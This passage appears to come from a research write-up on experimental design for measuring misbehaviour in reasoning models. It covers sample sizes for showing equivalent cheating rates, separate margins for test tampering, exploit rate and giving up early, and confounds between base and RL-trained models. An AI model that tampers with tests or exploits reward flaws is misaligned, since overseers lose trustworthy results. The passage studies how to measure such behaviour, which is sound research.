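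Showing that two models are equivalent often takes more runs than finding a difference. If both models really cheat 5% of the time, it takes about 900 independent runs per model to have an 80% chance of showing that their rates are within 3 percentage points of each other. A margin of 5 points would reduce this to about 325, but one model could then cheat nearly twice as often as the other and still count as equivalent. The margin should depend on the consequences of the behavior, so a developer might accept a larger gap in giving up early than in tampering with tests.

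Each property needs its own margin, because a student could be equivalent to its teacher in persistence but clearly different in exploit rate. Averaging the four results into a single score would hide the difference.

### What a shared base can't control for

Models that share a base have the same size, architecture and pretraining text, and their internal activations are easier to compare. They make a much better comparison than R1 and a 7B student.

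Models trained from the same base can still differ in their training problems, number of updates, maximum response length and prompt format. Hu and colleagues, for example, tested each zero-RL model with its developers' prompt format but tested the base without one, because the base performed best that way. In a test of behavior, such differences could change how a model interprets its task. The base may also follow instructions so poorly that its results are useful only on the simplest tasks.

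The base model may have learned to reason from traces before the experiment began. To avoid this problem, DeepSeek applied RL to an older model, Qwen2-Math-7B, which then scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's instruction-tuned version. RL can therefore teach reasoning to a model that was not trained on such traces, so older bases are a good choice for the RL-only condition.

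The effect of RL may also depend on the base model, since Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B differed in Khalifa and colleagues' experiment. The comparison therefore needs at least two unrelated base models, and even then the result might not hold for a model as large as R1. In DeepSeek's early work, RL substantially improved only models with 32 billion parameters or more.
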